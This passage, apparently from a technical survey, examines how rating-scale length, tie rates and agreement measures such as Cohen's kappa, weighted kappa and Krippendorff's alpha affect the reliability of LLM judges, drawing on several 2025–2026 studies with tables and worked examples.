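They chose five points because that scale had the most exact agreement and the smallest spread. Exact agreement is a weak reason, because exact matches become rarer on longer scales even when the judges' impressions are just as close. The test was also tiny. The judges agreed exactly on 12 samples with the five-point rubric and on 10 with the seven-point one.

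The spread is better evidence, since Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it for the length of the scale. Rounding alone would tend to make the spread larger on a coarser scale, yet the five-point rubric had the smallest. Five points may have been easier for the judges to apply consistently. But the spread didn't rise steadily with the number of points, since it was smaller on the ten-point rubric than on the six-point one. With 30 samples, the differences could be noise. The test also included no scale shorter than five points, so it can't show whether two or three points would have been better.

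### Pass/fail or partial credit

Evaluators who prefer pass/fail usually argue that it is consistent and easy to define. One sentence can define a pass, but even the person who wrote the rubric may struggle to explain the difference between a 3 and a 4. Pulipaka and colleagues gave a similar reason for using only three levels (failure, partial success and success) in another part of their benchmark. They had found in a pilot that finer distinctions were hard to validate.

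Longer scales can have clear definitions too. Choi and colleagues found that more detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, with the number of levels unchanged. A short scale mainly reduces the work of writing the definitions.

The argument for more levels is that answers can be partly right. Suppose System X gives a fully correct answer to 40% of prompts and a half-right answer to the rest, while System Y gives a fully correct answer to 50% and a useless answer to the rest. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, X averages 0.70 and Y 0.50. If only a fully correct answer passes, Y wins by 50% to 40%. If a half-right answer also passes, X wins by 100% to 50%. With a pass/fail scale, the evaluator still has to decide what a half-right answer is worth, but can only give it no credit or full credit.

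In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be strong evidence for including a middle level. Their six judges scored plans in which an AI agent lists the software tools it will call and in what order, rather than free text. The judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and a program produced reference scores by comparing the plan with a known correct one. Verma and colleagues ranked the judges by how well they matched the reference scores. When they reduced the verdicts to two levels, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (Spearman correlation 0.03).

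| Judge | Match with three levels | Match with two levels | Share of 0.5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

Much of this comes from how Verma and colleagues removed the middle level. They changed each 0.5 to 0 if the reference was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, without asking the judges again for a pass/fail verdict, so every 0.5 counted as correct. The two judges that gave 0.5 most often rose to the top, and a judge that gave 0.5 to everything would have had a perfect score. Verma and colleagues point out this inflation but still conclude that the middle verdict carries useful information and recommend keeping it. They may be right, but their test can't show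 it, because the reference, not the judge, determined which way each 0.5 went.

A fairer version uses one fixed rule for every 0.5, and Verma and colleagues publish enough verdict counts to work this out for two pairs of judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, the pair that agreed least, gave the same verdict in 70% of cases with three levels. They agree in about 73% of cases if 0.5 counts as a fail and about 97% if it counts as a pass. The second figure is much higher mainly because nearly everything passes under that rule. On a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the pair scores about 0.3 under either rule, compared with 0.225 with three levels.

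In about 97% of these two judges' disagreements, at least one of them had given the middle score of 0.5. An evaluator could take this as a reason to remove the middle level, or as a sign that the partly correct plans were the hard ones to score and that the judges needed a better definition of "partly".

The PersistBench data show a drawback of removing levels from a scale when a judge is compared with a human. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their chosen judge with a human annotator on 102 samples, first on the 1-to-5 scale and then with only two categories, counting scores of 3 or more as failures of the assistant.

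| Type of failure | Same score, five levels | Same verdict, two levels | Weighted kappa, five levels | Kappa, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using irrelevant memories | 54% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Flattering the user's stored beliefs | 54% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and the weighted version penalizes large gaps more than small ones. With only two levels the two versions are identical, so the columns are comparable. Collapsing the scale raised the match rate by about 25 percentage points but lowered kappa. Most disagreements on the five-level scale were by a single point, which weighted kappa barely penalizes. On the two-level scale, a one-point disagreement that crosses the boundary counts as much as any other.

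### How far the choice of measure explains the conflicts

Choi and colleagues' results support using more levels and Pulipaka and colleagues' support using fewer, but they hardly contradict each other, because the two studies overlap only at five and seven levels and measured different things there. Adding levels tends to improve measures of how finely the scores separate responses, but it also tends to lower the raw match rate. Preston and Colman found a similar improvement with human raters, in correlations that improved up to about seven levels.

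The choice of measure doesn't so easily explain why the 0-to-10 scale did worst in Li and colleagues' study, when people do well with ten levels. Coarseness can't be the reason, because the study allowed fractions throughout. The judges may have been slightly more lenient than people on that scale in particular. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* found that changing only the numbers on a scale can shift a judge's average, and such a shift lowers the ICC without affecting a correlation. With only 150 items, the result could also be due to chance.

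None of these four experiments had judges score the same free-text responses separately on pass/fail, three-level and five-level scales and then compared each set of scores with the same detailed human reference. Still, the calculation, the human data and Choi and colleagues' results all suggest that five levels separate responses better than three. The evidence for stopping at five levels instead of seven or ten is much weaker, and for LLM judges it comes largely from 30 samples.

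## How often responses tie, and what a tie costs

Two responses tie when the same judge gives them the same score. Published tie rates are hard to compare because the term refers to at least four different quantities.

### Four tie rates

- The dataset-wide tie rate is the share of tied pairs among all pairs of responses, including pairs that answer different prompts.
- The within-prompt tie rate counts only pairs of responses to the same prompt.
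- The top-tie rate is the share of prompts on which two or more responses share the judge's highest score for that prompt.
- The explicit tie rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge that sees both responses calls a tie.

Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, so the tie rate is usually higher within prompts than across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of responses to an easy prompt and a hard one, and a judge gives every response to the easy prompt a 5 and every response to the hard prompt a 1. All pairs within a prompt tie, but only about half of the pairs in the whole dataset do.

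Top ties can be common even if few pairs tie. In the example of ten responses, Judge A ties 18% of the pairs but gives its highest score to both the first and the ninth response, which is a top tie. Judges can also call far fewer ties when comparing responses directly than when scoring them separately. Landesberg's judge called a tie in 3.9% of direct comparisons, while its separate scores tied on 59.8% of the same pairs.

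### Tie probability and effective levels

The tie probability is the chance that two responses drawn at random from a dataset have the same score. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of responses at each level,

tie probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Judge A gave one 1, one 2, two 3s, four 4s and two 5s, so its tie probability is

0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.26

The inverse of Judge A's tie probability, 1/0.26 = 3.8, is its effective number of levels. Its scores tie as often as they would if they were spread equally over 3.8 levels, although it used five of the scale's six levels. Judge B spread its scores a little more evenly, with a tie probability of 0.22 and 4.5 effective levels.

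Counting the pairs directly gives lower figures. Ten responses form 45 distinct pairs. Judge A's four 4s make six tied pairs, and its two 3s and two 5s make one each, for a total of 8 out of 45, or 18%. Judge B ties 6 of the 45, or 13%. The formula gives a higher figure because it allows the same response to be drawn twice, and a response always ties with itself. For n responses,

tie probability = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × share of distinct pairs that tie

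For Judge A this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.178 = 0.26. The two figures are almost identical with thousands of responses. With four or eight responses to a prompt they differ widely, and the direct count is better to report.

A scale with K levels has a tie probability of at least 1/K, because

tie probability = 1/K + (p₁ − 1/K)² + (p₂ − 1/K)² + …

and the squares cannot be negative. The minimum is 0.5 for pass/fail, 0.2 for five levels and about 0.01 for whole numbers from 0 to 100. A judge reaches it only by using all the levels equally often. If 70% of responses get the top score on a five-level scale and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, the tie probability is 0.51. That is slightly worse than a pass/fail scale on which half the responses pass.

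### Crowding near the top of the scale

LLM judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the 10-point scale, the chosen responses often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

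Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires the preferred response to score higher, while lenient agreement also counts a tie as correct. The difference between the two rates is therefore the share of tied pairs.

| Judge | Strict, 1 to 5 | Lenient, 1 to 5 | Tied, 1 to 5 | Strict, 1 to 10 | Lenient, 1 to 10 | Tied, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
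| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 38.9% | 83.1% | 44.2% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 33.8% | 87.0% | 53.2% | 43.2% | 78.8% | 35.6% |

The shorter scale looks better by lenient agreement and worse by strict agreement. A fairer measure gives each tie half credit, which is the average result of breaking ties at random. With half credit, the 12 judges average 60.4% on the 1-to-5 scale and 61.0% on the 1-to-10 scale, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

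The longer scale reduced ties for every judge, by 17.6 percentage points on average. Correct orderings rose by 9.4 points and wrong ones by 8.2, so on the pairs that the shorter scale had tied, most of these judges apparently did little better than chance. Some of the new orderings were probably noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3 70B, one of the better judges, gained more than average. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, counting each tie as half correct. All 12 judges are old models by now, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra levels.

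Some judges cluster their scores much more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, but two Qwen3 models gave scores clustered near 10. For both Qwen3 models, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem. This can happen when a few very low scores pull the average down and the rest are near 10.

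The crowding had little effect on accuracy in that study. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half. The larger Qwen3 model, whose scores were the most crowded, reached 69.5%, compared with 71.4% for the larger GPT-OSS model. But each judge scored every solution 64 times, and averaging that many scores breaks most ties. Crowding would probably lower accuracy more if a judge scored each solution only once.

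### Ties in five scoring formats

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how much the scale affects ties. They used 15,406 responses from a mix of models to 4,000 prompts. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B) scored every response in five formats, without random sampling.

Three of the formats were pointwise: accept or reject, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. Their prompts differed only in the final instruction. In the other two formats the judge compared two responses and chose one of five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better". The anchored format compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. The tournament format compared every pair of responses to a prompt once and averaged each response's results.

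The table gives the range over the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice was also a top choice according to GPT-4's scores, which served as the reference. Picking at random would match the reference 36% of the time.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a top tie | Top choice matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
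| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0-to-100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the 1-to-5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. The judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. DeepSeek gave one of four scores (45, 65, 75 or 85) 70% of the time.

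The effective number of levels is also more stable than a count of the distinct values used. When Gondara and colleagues looked at random thirds of the responses, DeepSeek's count dropped from 37 to an average of 28 because rare scores were missing, while its effective number stayed at 7.0.

Across the 15 combinations of judge and format, the format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability and the judge for 0.4%. Gondara and colleagues point out that much of the format's effect is arithmetic, because a pass/fail scale cannot have a tie probability below 0.5. When they measured only how far tie probability exceeded each format's minimum, the format's share fell to 54%. Most of the remaining variation depended on the particular combination of judge and format.

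The high top-tie rate for accept/reject is close to what chance would produce. If each of four responses to a prompt has an independent 50% chance of passing, exactly one will pass on 25% of prompts. On the other 75%, the top score is tied because either several responses pass or none does. A pass rate of 25% would minimize top ties, but 58% of prompts would still have one.

The anchored format shows why a dataset-wide tie probability can't replace the top-tie rate. With DeepSeek as the judge, the anchored format had a higher tie probability than the 1-to-5 scale (0.37 versus 0.24) but a top tie on fewer prompts (23% versus 60%). An anchored score compares a response with another answer to the same prompt, so it probably separates responses better within prompts than across them.

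Having few ties doesn't make a format accurate either. The tournament had by far the fewest, but for every judge, its top choices matched the reference less often than those of the 0-to-100 scale. One reason is that the judges favored responses based on their position in the comparison. Scores with decimals would also rarely tie, even if they were random. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, reports that LLM judges restricted to whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while its own reward models, which output decimals, tied on about 1% or fewer.

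### When a tie is the right answer

If two responses are equally good, a tie is correct, and forcing the judge to separate them only adds noise. If one is better, a tie hides the difference. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the responses other than the judge's scores.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash compare pairs of answers and reply A, B or tie. One answer in each pair displayed citations, which can sway a judge even when they add nothing. With plain instructions, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer 85.8% of the time on one set of pairs whose two answers had the same content. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a series of stricter prompts that told the judges to ignore citations.

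On pairs with the same content, more ties meant the stricter prompts were working. Ties were also reasonable on 100 pairs where one answer was only slightly more specific. At least one human annotator called a tie on 96% of these pairs, and the judges did so on 96–100% under two of the stricter prompts.

The prompts made judgments worse on a set of 100 other pairs, where both answers reached the right conclusion but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the argument. Humans called a tie on only 9 of these. With plain instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the more complete answer every time. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude called a tie on 42 of the pairs and DeepSeek on 33, and for each judge, humans had also called a tie on only 5 of those pairs. The judges still picked correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so the problem would not have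 shown up in a test that used only clear-cut cases.

Explicit tie rates also vary widely with the judge. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B returned a tie in up to 92% of comparisons between arguments when it reasoned before judging. Larger models returned fewer ties.

Some published tie rates count contradictory choices rather than tie verdicts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, with no option to call a tie. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever a model's two choices contradicted each other, which happened on 24% to 45% of pairs. They interpret such a contradiction as the model treating the passages as equally relevant.

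That interpretation is doubtful, and "inconsistent verdicts" would be a better name for these contradictions. A judge that always picked the first passage would have a tie rate of 100% by this definition without comparing the passages. In about three-quarters of the contradictions, the model assigned its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders.

People also call ties, so the right tie rate is rarely zero. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% per pair of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The rate was 21.1% when the two models were nearly equal in quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found ties in roughly 30–40% of comparisons in three Arena datasets, with almost no link to how close the models' ratings were. Ties were about 35% more likely on very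 easy questions and on highly objective ones. The two studies differ on whether ties mean that the models are similar, but some ties reflect the question more than the models.

Judges that output decimals almost never tie exactly, so they need a different test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses questions with several correct answers. It checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

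### Why ties hurt selection more than averages

In the rounding model, averaging over many prompts can recover a quality difference even when the responses tie on most of them. Suppose System X's response is better than System Y's by 0.05 on every prompt, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and quality varies evenly across prompts. With five levels and no noise, one of the four boundaries falls between the two responses on about 4 × 0.05 = 20% of prompts. X scores 0.25 higher on those prompts and ties with Y on the other 80%. The average difference is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, exactly the true difference.

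Someone who used the same scores to pick the better response to each prompt would have to toss a coin on 80% of the prompts. They would choose correctly 60% of the time overall, and more prompts wouldn't raise that rate, because each choice depends only on that prompt's scores.

Averages lose this protection when most scores are at the top of the scale. If nearly all responses from both systems are good enough for a 5, the two responses to a prompt rarely get different scores, so the difference between the systems' averages shrinks too. Adding prompts makes the estimate of that difference more precise but does not undo the shrinkage.

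The quality lost to a tie in selection depends on how much the tied responses differ. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, a random choice has an expected quality of about 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best candidate. If the best candidate were also about 0.70, the tie would lose almost nothing.

In the study by Gondara and colleagues, switching from accept/reject to a 0-to-100 scale increased the share of top choices that matched the reference by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 50.5% to 60.7%. Still, a judge that tied responses for first place on more than three-quarters of prompts did much better than random choice, because it avoided many of the responses that deserved rejection. Kendall's tau-b, a common rank correlation, would not have shown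 the finer scale's advantage, because it was highest for accept/reject with two of the three judges.

### What ties cost in training

Ties matter in some kinds of reinforcement learning for the same reason as in selection. In GRPO, a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. If all the responses tie, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether a solution works. If the judge gives every response in the group the same score, only the test affects the ranking.

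Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured such ties while training two small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per prompt. They used

within-prompt tie rate = average over prompts of (tied pairs / all pairs)

If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) tie. The model can still learn from this group because two responses score lower than the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted the groups in which all eight responses tied.

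In one comparison, the judge scored each checklist item using either true/false or a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, it also improved test results in seven of eight comparisons, though most of the gains were small. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ties also became rarer, but test results improved in only three of eight. As in Girrbach and colleagues' results, breaking ties helped mainly when the judge was good enough to break them correctly.

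Another of their comparisons suggests that training can tolerate many ties. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without explaining its verdicts, the tie rate for one model rose from 35% to 69%, and the share of groups with no differences rose from 6% to 39%. The trained model still did just as well on both medical tests, scoring 0.262 and 0.323, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge explained its verdicts. However, the tie rates come from a single training run.

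Gondara and colleagues studied a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate responses that a judge has selected. Using DeepSeek's scores, they picked the top response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They did this for all five formats and for two baselines, random responses and the longest ones. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B for each combination and three on all the data, 66 in total. For 300 new prompts, four other judges then compared each model's answer with a strong existing answer.

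Selection by a judge clearly helped. When half the prompts were kept, models trained on responses selected with the 1-to-5 scale scored 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on randomly selected ones, depending on the evaluating judge. The gain was 4 to 9 points for the 0-to-100 scale and 3 to 9 for accept/reject. But no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

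This null result doesn't show that ties are harmless. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more, and its confidence intervals exclude only differences larger than 6 to 11 points, which is about as large as the whole benefit of selection. Accept/reject did worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluating judge and amount of data, and worse than the 0-to-100 scale in 11. The four judges evaluated the same models on the same prompts, so the 12 results aren't independent, but they suggest a small disadvantage.

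The effect may well be small for this kind of training. At the 10% level, the subsets chosen using any two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples, yet the resulting models were about equally good. Many different sets of acceptable responses seem to work, so training doesn't require the best answer to each prompt. But a user who receives only one of four candidate answers has no other examples to make up for a bad pick.

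## How disagreement between judges is measured

Two judges can disagree because one is consistently harsher or because they differ on particular responses. Measures of disagreement weigh these causes differently, so which judges seem closest can depend on the measure. In the example of ten responses, Judge C is one level harsher than Judge A, while Judge B disagrees with A mainly on the ninth response, which A scores 5 and B scores 1.

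### Matches and gaps

The simplest measures compare the two judges' scores for each response. Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from both judges, and agreement within one level also counts responses whose scores differ by one level. The large-gap rate is the share of responses whose scores differ by at least a chosen number of levels, here two. The mean gap is the average absolute difference between the two scores, and the maximum gap is the largest.

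| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 0% |
| Agreement within one level | 90% | 100% |
| Large-gap rate (two levels or more) | 10% | 0% |
| Mean gap | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Maximum gap | 4 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Exact agreement counts only the responses on which two judges choose the same level. A and C never do, so their agreement is 0%, even though A's scores can be worked out from C's. Agreement within one level and the large-gap rate don't reflect C's severity at all. The mean gap does, but it doesn't show whether the gap is a steady shift. For that, we also need the difference between the judges' averages. C's average is 1.0 below A's, the same as the mean gap, so all of their disagreement is due to severity. B's average is only 0.4 below A's, and that difference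 comes entirely from the ninth response.

Judges with a low large-gap rate can still make different pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 4, A and C reach opposite verdicts on four responses, although their scores have no large gaps. A and B do so on only two.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for the matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (exact agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

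Chance agreement is the product of the two judges' shares for each level, added up over all levels. For example, A gives 40% of responses a score of 4 and B gives 20% that score, so by chance they would both give 8% of responses a 4. Over all levels, chance agreement for A and B is 21%, and their kappa is (0.70 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.62. A and C agree less often than they would by chance, so their kappa is negative.

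Ordinary kappa, like exact agreement, gives no credit for near misses. Weighted kappa charges a penalty that grows with the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty / average penalty if the scores were paired at random)

The usual penalty is the square of the gap, which gives quadratic-weighted kappa. The average penalty under random pairing is then the sum of the two judges' variances and the squared difference between their averages. For A and B,

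1 − 1.8 / (1.45 + 1.89 + 0.16) = 0.49

and for A and C,

1 − 1.0 / (1.45 + 1.45 + 1.00) = 0.74

Squaring makes a four-level gap count 16 times as much as a one-level gap, so the ninth response contributes 16 of the 18 penalty points between A and B. Without it, their quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.92. With linear weights, where the penalty is the gap itself, A agrees better with B than with C, but quadratic weights reverse that order. A report that gives only "weighted kappa" therefore omits a choice that can change which judges appear to agree better.

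Krippendorff's alpha works in much the same way, but it calculates the expected disagreement by pooling all the judges' scores and comparing random pairs from the pool. It can therefore handle more than two judges, and judges who each score only some of the responses. It also requires choosing how to penalize mismatches. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is 0.63 for judges A and B and −0.23 for A and C. If the penalty is the squared gap between scores, alpha is 0.50 for A and B and 0.72 for A and C.

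Alpha can be near zero even when experts score on a short scale. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts scored about 300 product ideas on scales with four or five levels. For ideas about language technology, alpha ranged from −0.23 on whether users needed the product to 0.48 on market size. The experts' average scores also differed widely, and such differences in severity lower alpha.

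Pairs of experts agreed more on which ideas scored above their own median. Hirota and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts share some standards and differ mainly in how they use the scale. That may be so, but this overlap isn't comparable to alpha. It is the number of ideas that both experts picked divided by the number that either picked, so two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33 and an alpha of about 0.

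### How much of the drop from match rate to kappa is chance

A judge's match rate can be much higher than its kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on three benchmarks of pairwise comparisons. On MT-Bench, where the label could be A, B or tie, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The match rate was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than the kappa for every judge, a difference that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

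Chance agreement explains only part of this. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

match rate − kappa = (1 − match rate) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time. Correcting for chance should lower that by 7.5 points, to a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa was 0.51.

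Ties probably account for the rest. The match rate leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 implies a match rate of about 67% over all comparisons. Leaving out ties would then account for about half of the 34-point difference, and chance for the other half. The results on RewardBench, which has no human ties, support this explanation. The difference there averaged only about 10 points, and Gemini's match rate of 95.6% would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

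The choice between match rate and kappa can change a judge's rank. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked 6th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by match rate but 13th by kappa, as we would expect of a judge that seldom calls a tie. An evaluator who cares about ties should ask for the match rate over all comparisons as well as kappa.

Kappas from different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. Among 21 judges ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness instead of human preference. The kappas were so close together on MT-Bench that small differences moved a judge several places, while on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

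High agreement between a judge's repeated verdicts is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had the study's highest alpha across repeated runs on MT-Bench (0.99), but also the strongest bias toward responses in a particular position.

### Large-gap rates do not transfer between scales

The large-gap rate appeals to evaluators because it picks out the disagreements that seem most serious. But a gap of two levels is half the range on a five-level scale and the whole range on a three-level scale. If two judges choose among K levels at random, the chance that they differ by at least g levels is

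(K − g)(K − g + 1) / K²

| Number of levels | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judges differ by two levels or more | 0% | 22% | 48% | 56% | 72% |
| Random judges differ by half the range or more | 50% | 67% | 48% | 33% | 30% |

A large-gap rate of 20% is therefore much better than chance with five levels and hardly better than chance with three. Switching from five levels to three can cut the rate by more than half even if the judges know nothing about the responses. Defining a large gap as a share of the range doesn't solve the problem, as the last row shows.

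These baselines assume that judges use all levels equally often, which they rarely do. A better baseline pairs the two judges' actual scores at random, as kappa does. For A and B, this gives an expected large-gap rate of 43%, compared with the observed 10%. If two judges give only 4s and 5s, the expected and observed rates are both zero, regardless of how often the judges agree.

A report of a large-gap rate should therefore state the threshold, the number of levels and the rate expected by chance. Someone should also read the responses with large gaps, which in the example means only the ninth.

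### Maximum gaps

The maximum gap is even harder to interpret, because it depends on a single response and tends to grow as judges score more responses. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems for answering questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had written from them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored both systems' answers to 13 questions on four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

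Cochran registered in advance that if the judges differed by more than two points on any answer, the analysis would use the average of their scores for that criterion. This rule applied to all four criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum gap | Mean gap | Gemini's average minus GPT-5.4's | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the sources | 6 | 2.96 | +2.27 | 0.04 |
| Awareness of conflicting findings | 8 | 2.04 | +1.50 | 0.24 |
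| Structure of the answer | 4 | 1.35 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| Links between papers | 6 | 1.27 | +0.19 | 0.81 |

The maximum gap between the judges' scores was 6 both for grounding, where their agreement was close to chance, and for links between papers, where they agreed well. Cochran calls the maximum gap "a worst-case statistic" that a single answer can change.

Such a rule is also more likely to apply when there are more answers. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of a gap above two points, the chance of at least one such gap is 26% with six answers and 74% with 26. Cochran originally planned to have the second judge score only three questions, or six answers per criterion. On those six, the maximum gap was 4 for conflicting findings and 3 for links between papers. On all 26, the maximum gaps were 8 and 6.

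Averaging the judges' scores left their disagreement unexplained. On three questions that tested the grounding of single facts, GPT-5.4 scored the retrieval system 2.0 points higher than the wiki on average, while Gemini scored it 0.67 points lower. On one of these questions, GPT-5.4 gave the retrieval system a 9 and the wiki a 6, but Gemini gave them a 4 and a 10. The averaged scores favored retrieval by 0.67 points and passed the registered test, which retrieval would have failed on Gemini's scores alone.

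In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 judged whether cited passages supported the claims in the answers, and two people checked 100 of these claims. The people agreed with each other on 94 claims but with GPT-5.4 on only 54 and 50. Checking these disagreements exposed an error in the scoring script, which had cut each passage to its first 1,500 characters. The cut affected almost all of the retrieval system's cited claims and none of the wiki's. With full passages, GPT-5.4 agreed with the two people on 69 and 65 claims, and the wiki's large initial advantage disappeared.

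### Sending large gaps to a third rater

Essay examiners have long used large gaps between scores to decide which essays to score again. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe such a procedure for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. One person scores the essay, and the testing organization ETS uses a score from its e-rater software only to check the human score. If there is no discrepancy, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

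This limits the harm that a biased scoring program can do. For *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), researchers deliberately biased the software, as if ETS had trained it on weaker test takers. The need for another reading rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score also rose, probably because more essays got a second human reading.

Evaluators could do the same with two LLM judges, using a person as the third rater. The person's score adds information where the judges disagree most, which averaging their scores does not. With a threshold of two levels, one response in ten from A and B would go to a person, but none from A and C would. Evaluators would therefore need to check separately against human scores for a steady difference in severity. This method would also miss mistakes that both judges make.

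### When judges agree with each other but not with every expert

LLM judges can agree closely with each other on a question that divides experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. All of them had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

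Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for three leading LLM judges. The difference came almost entirely from three answers to one question. Each had the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case, and the grading rules didn't specify how much to lower the score for that omission. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and scored the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two scored them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLM judges.

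The published scores also show that two pairs of judges can have similar rates of exact agreement but differ in how far apart their scores are. The strict examiner and one of the lenient examiners gave the same score to 4 of the 15 answers, and the two lenient examiners gave the same score to 5. But the mean gap was 1.9 points for the first pair and 0.8 for the second. The first pair differed by at least four points on four answers, while the second pair never differed by that much.

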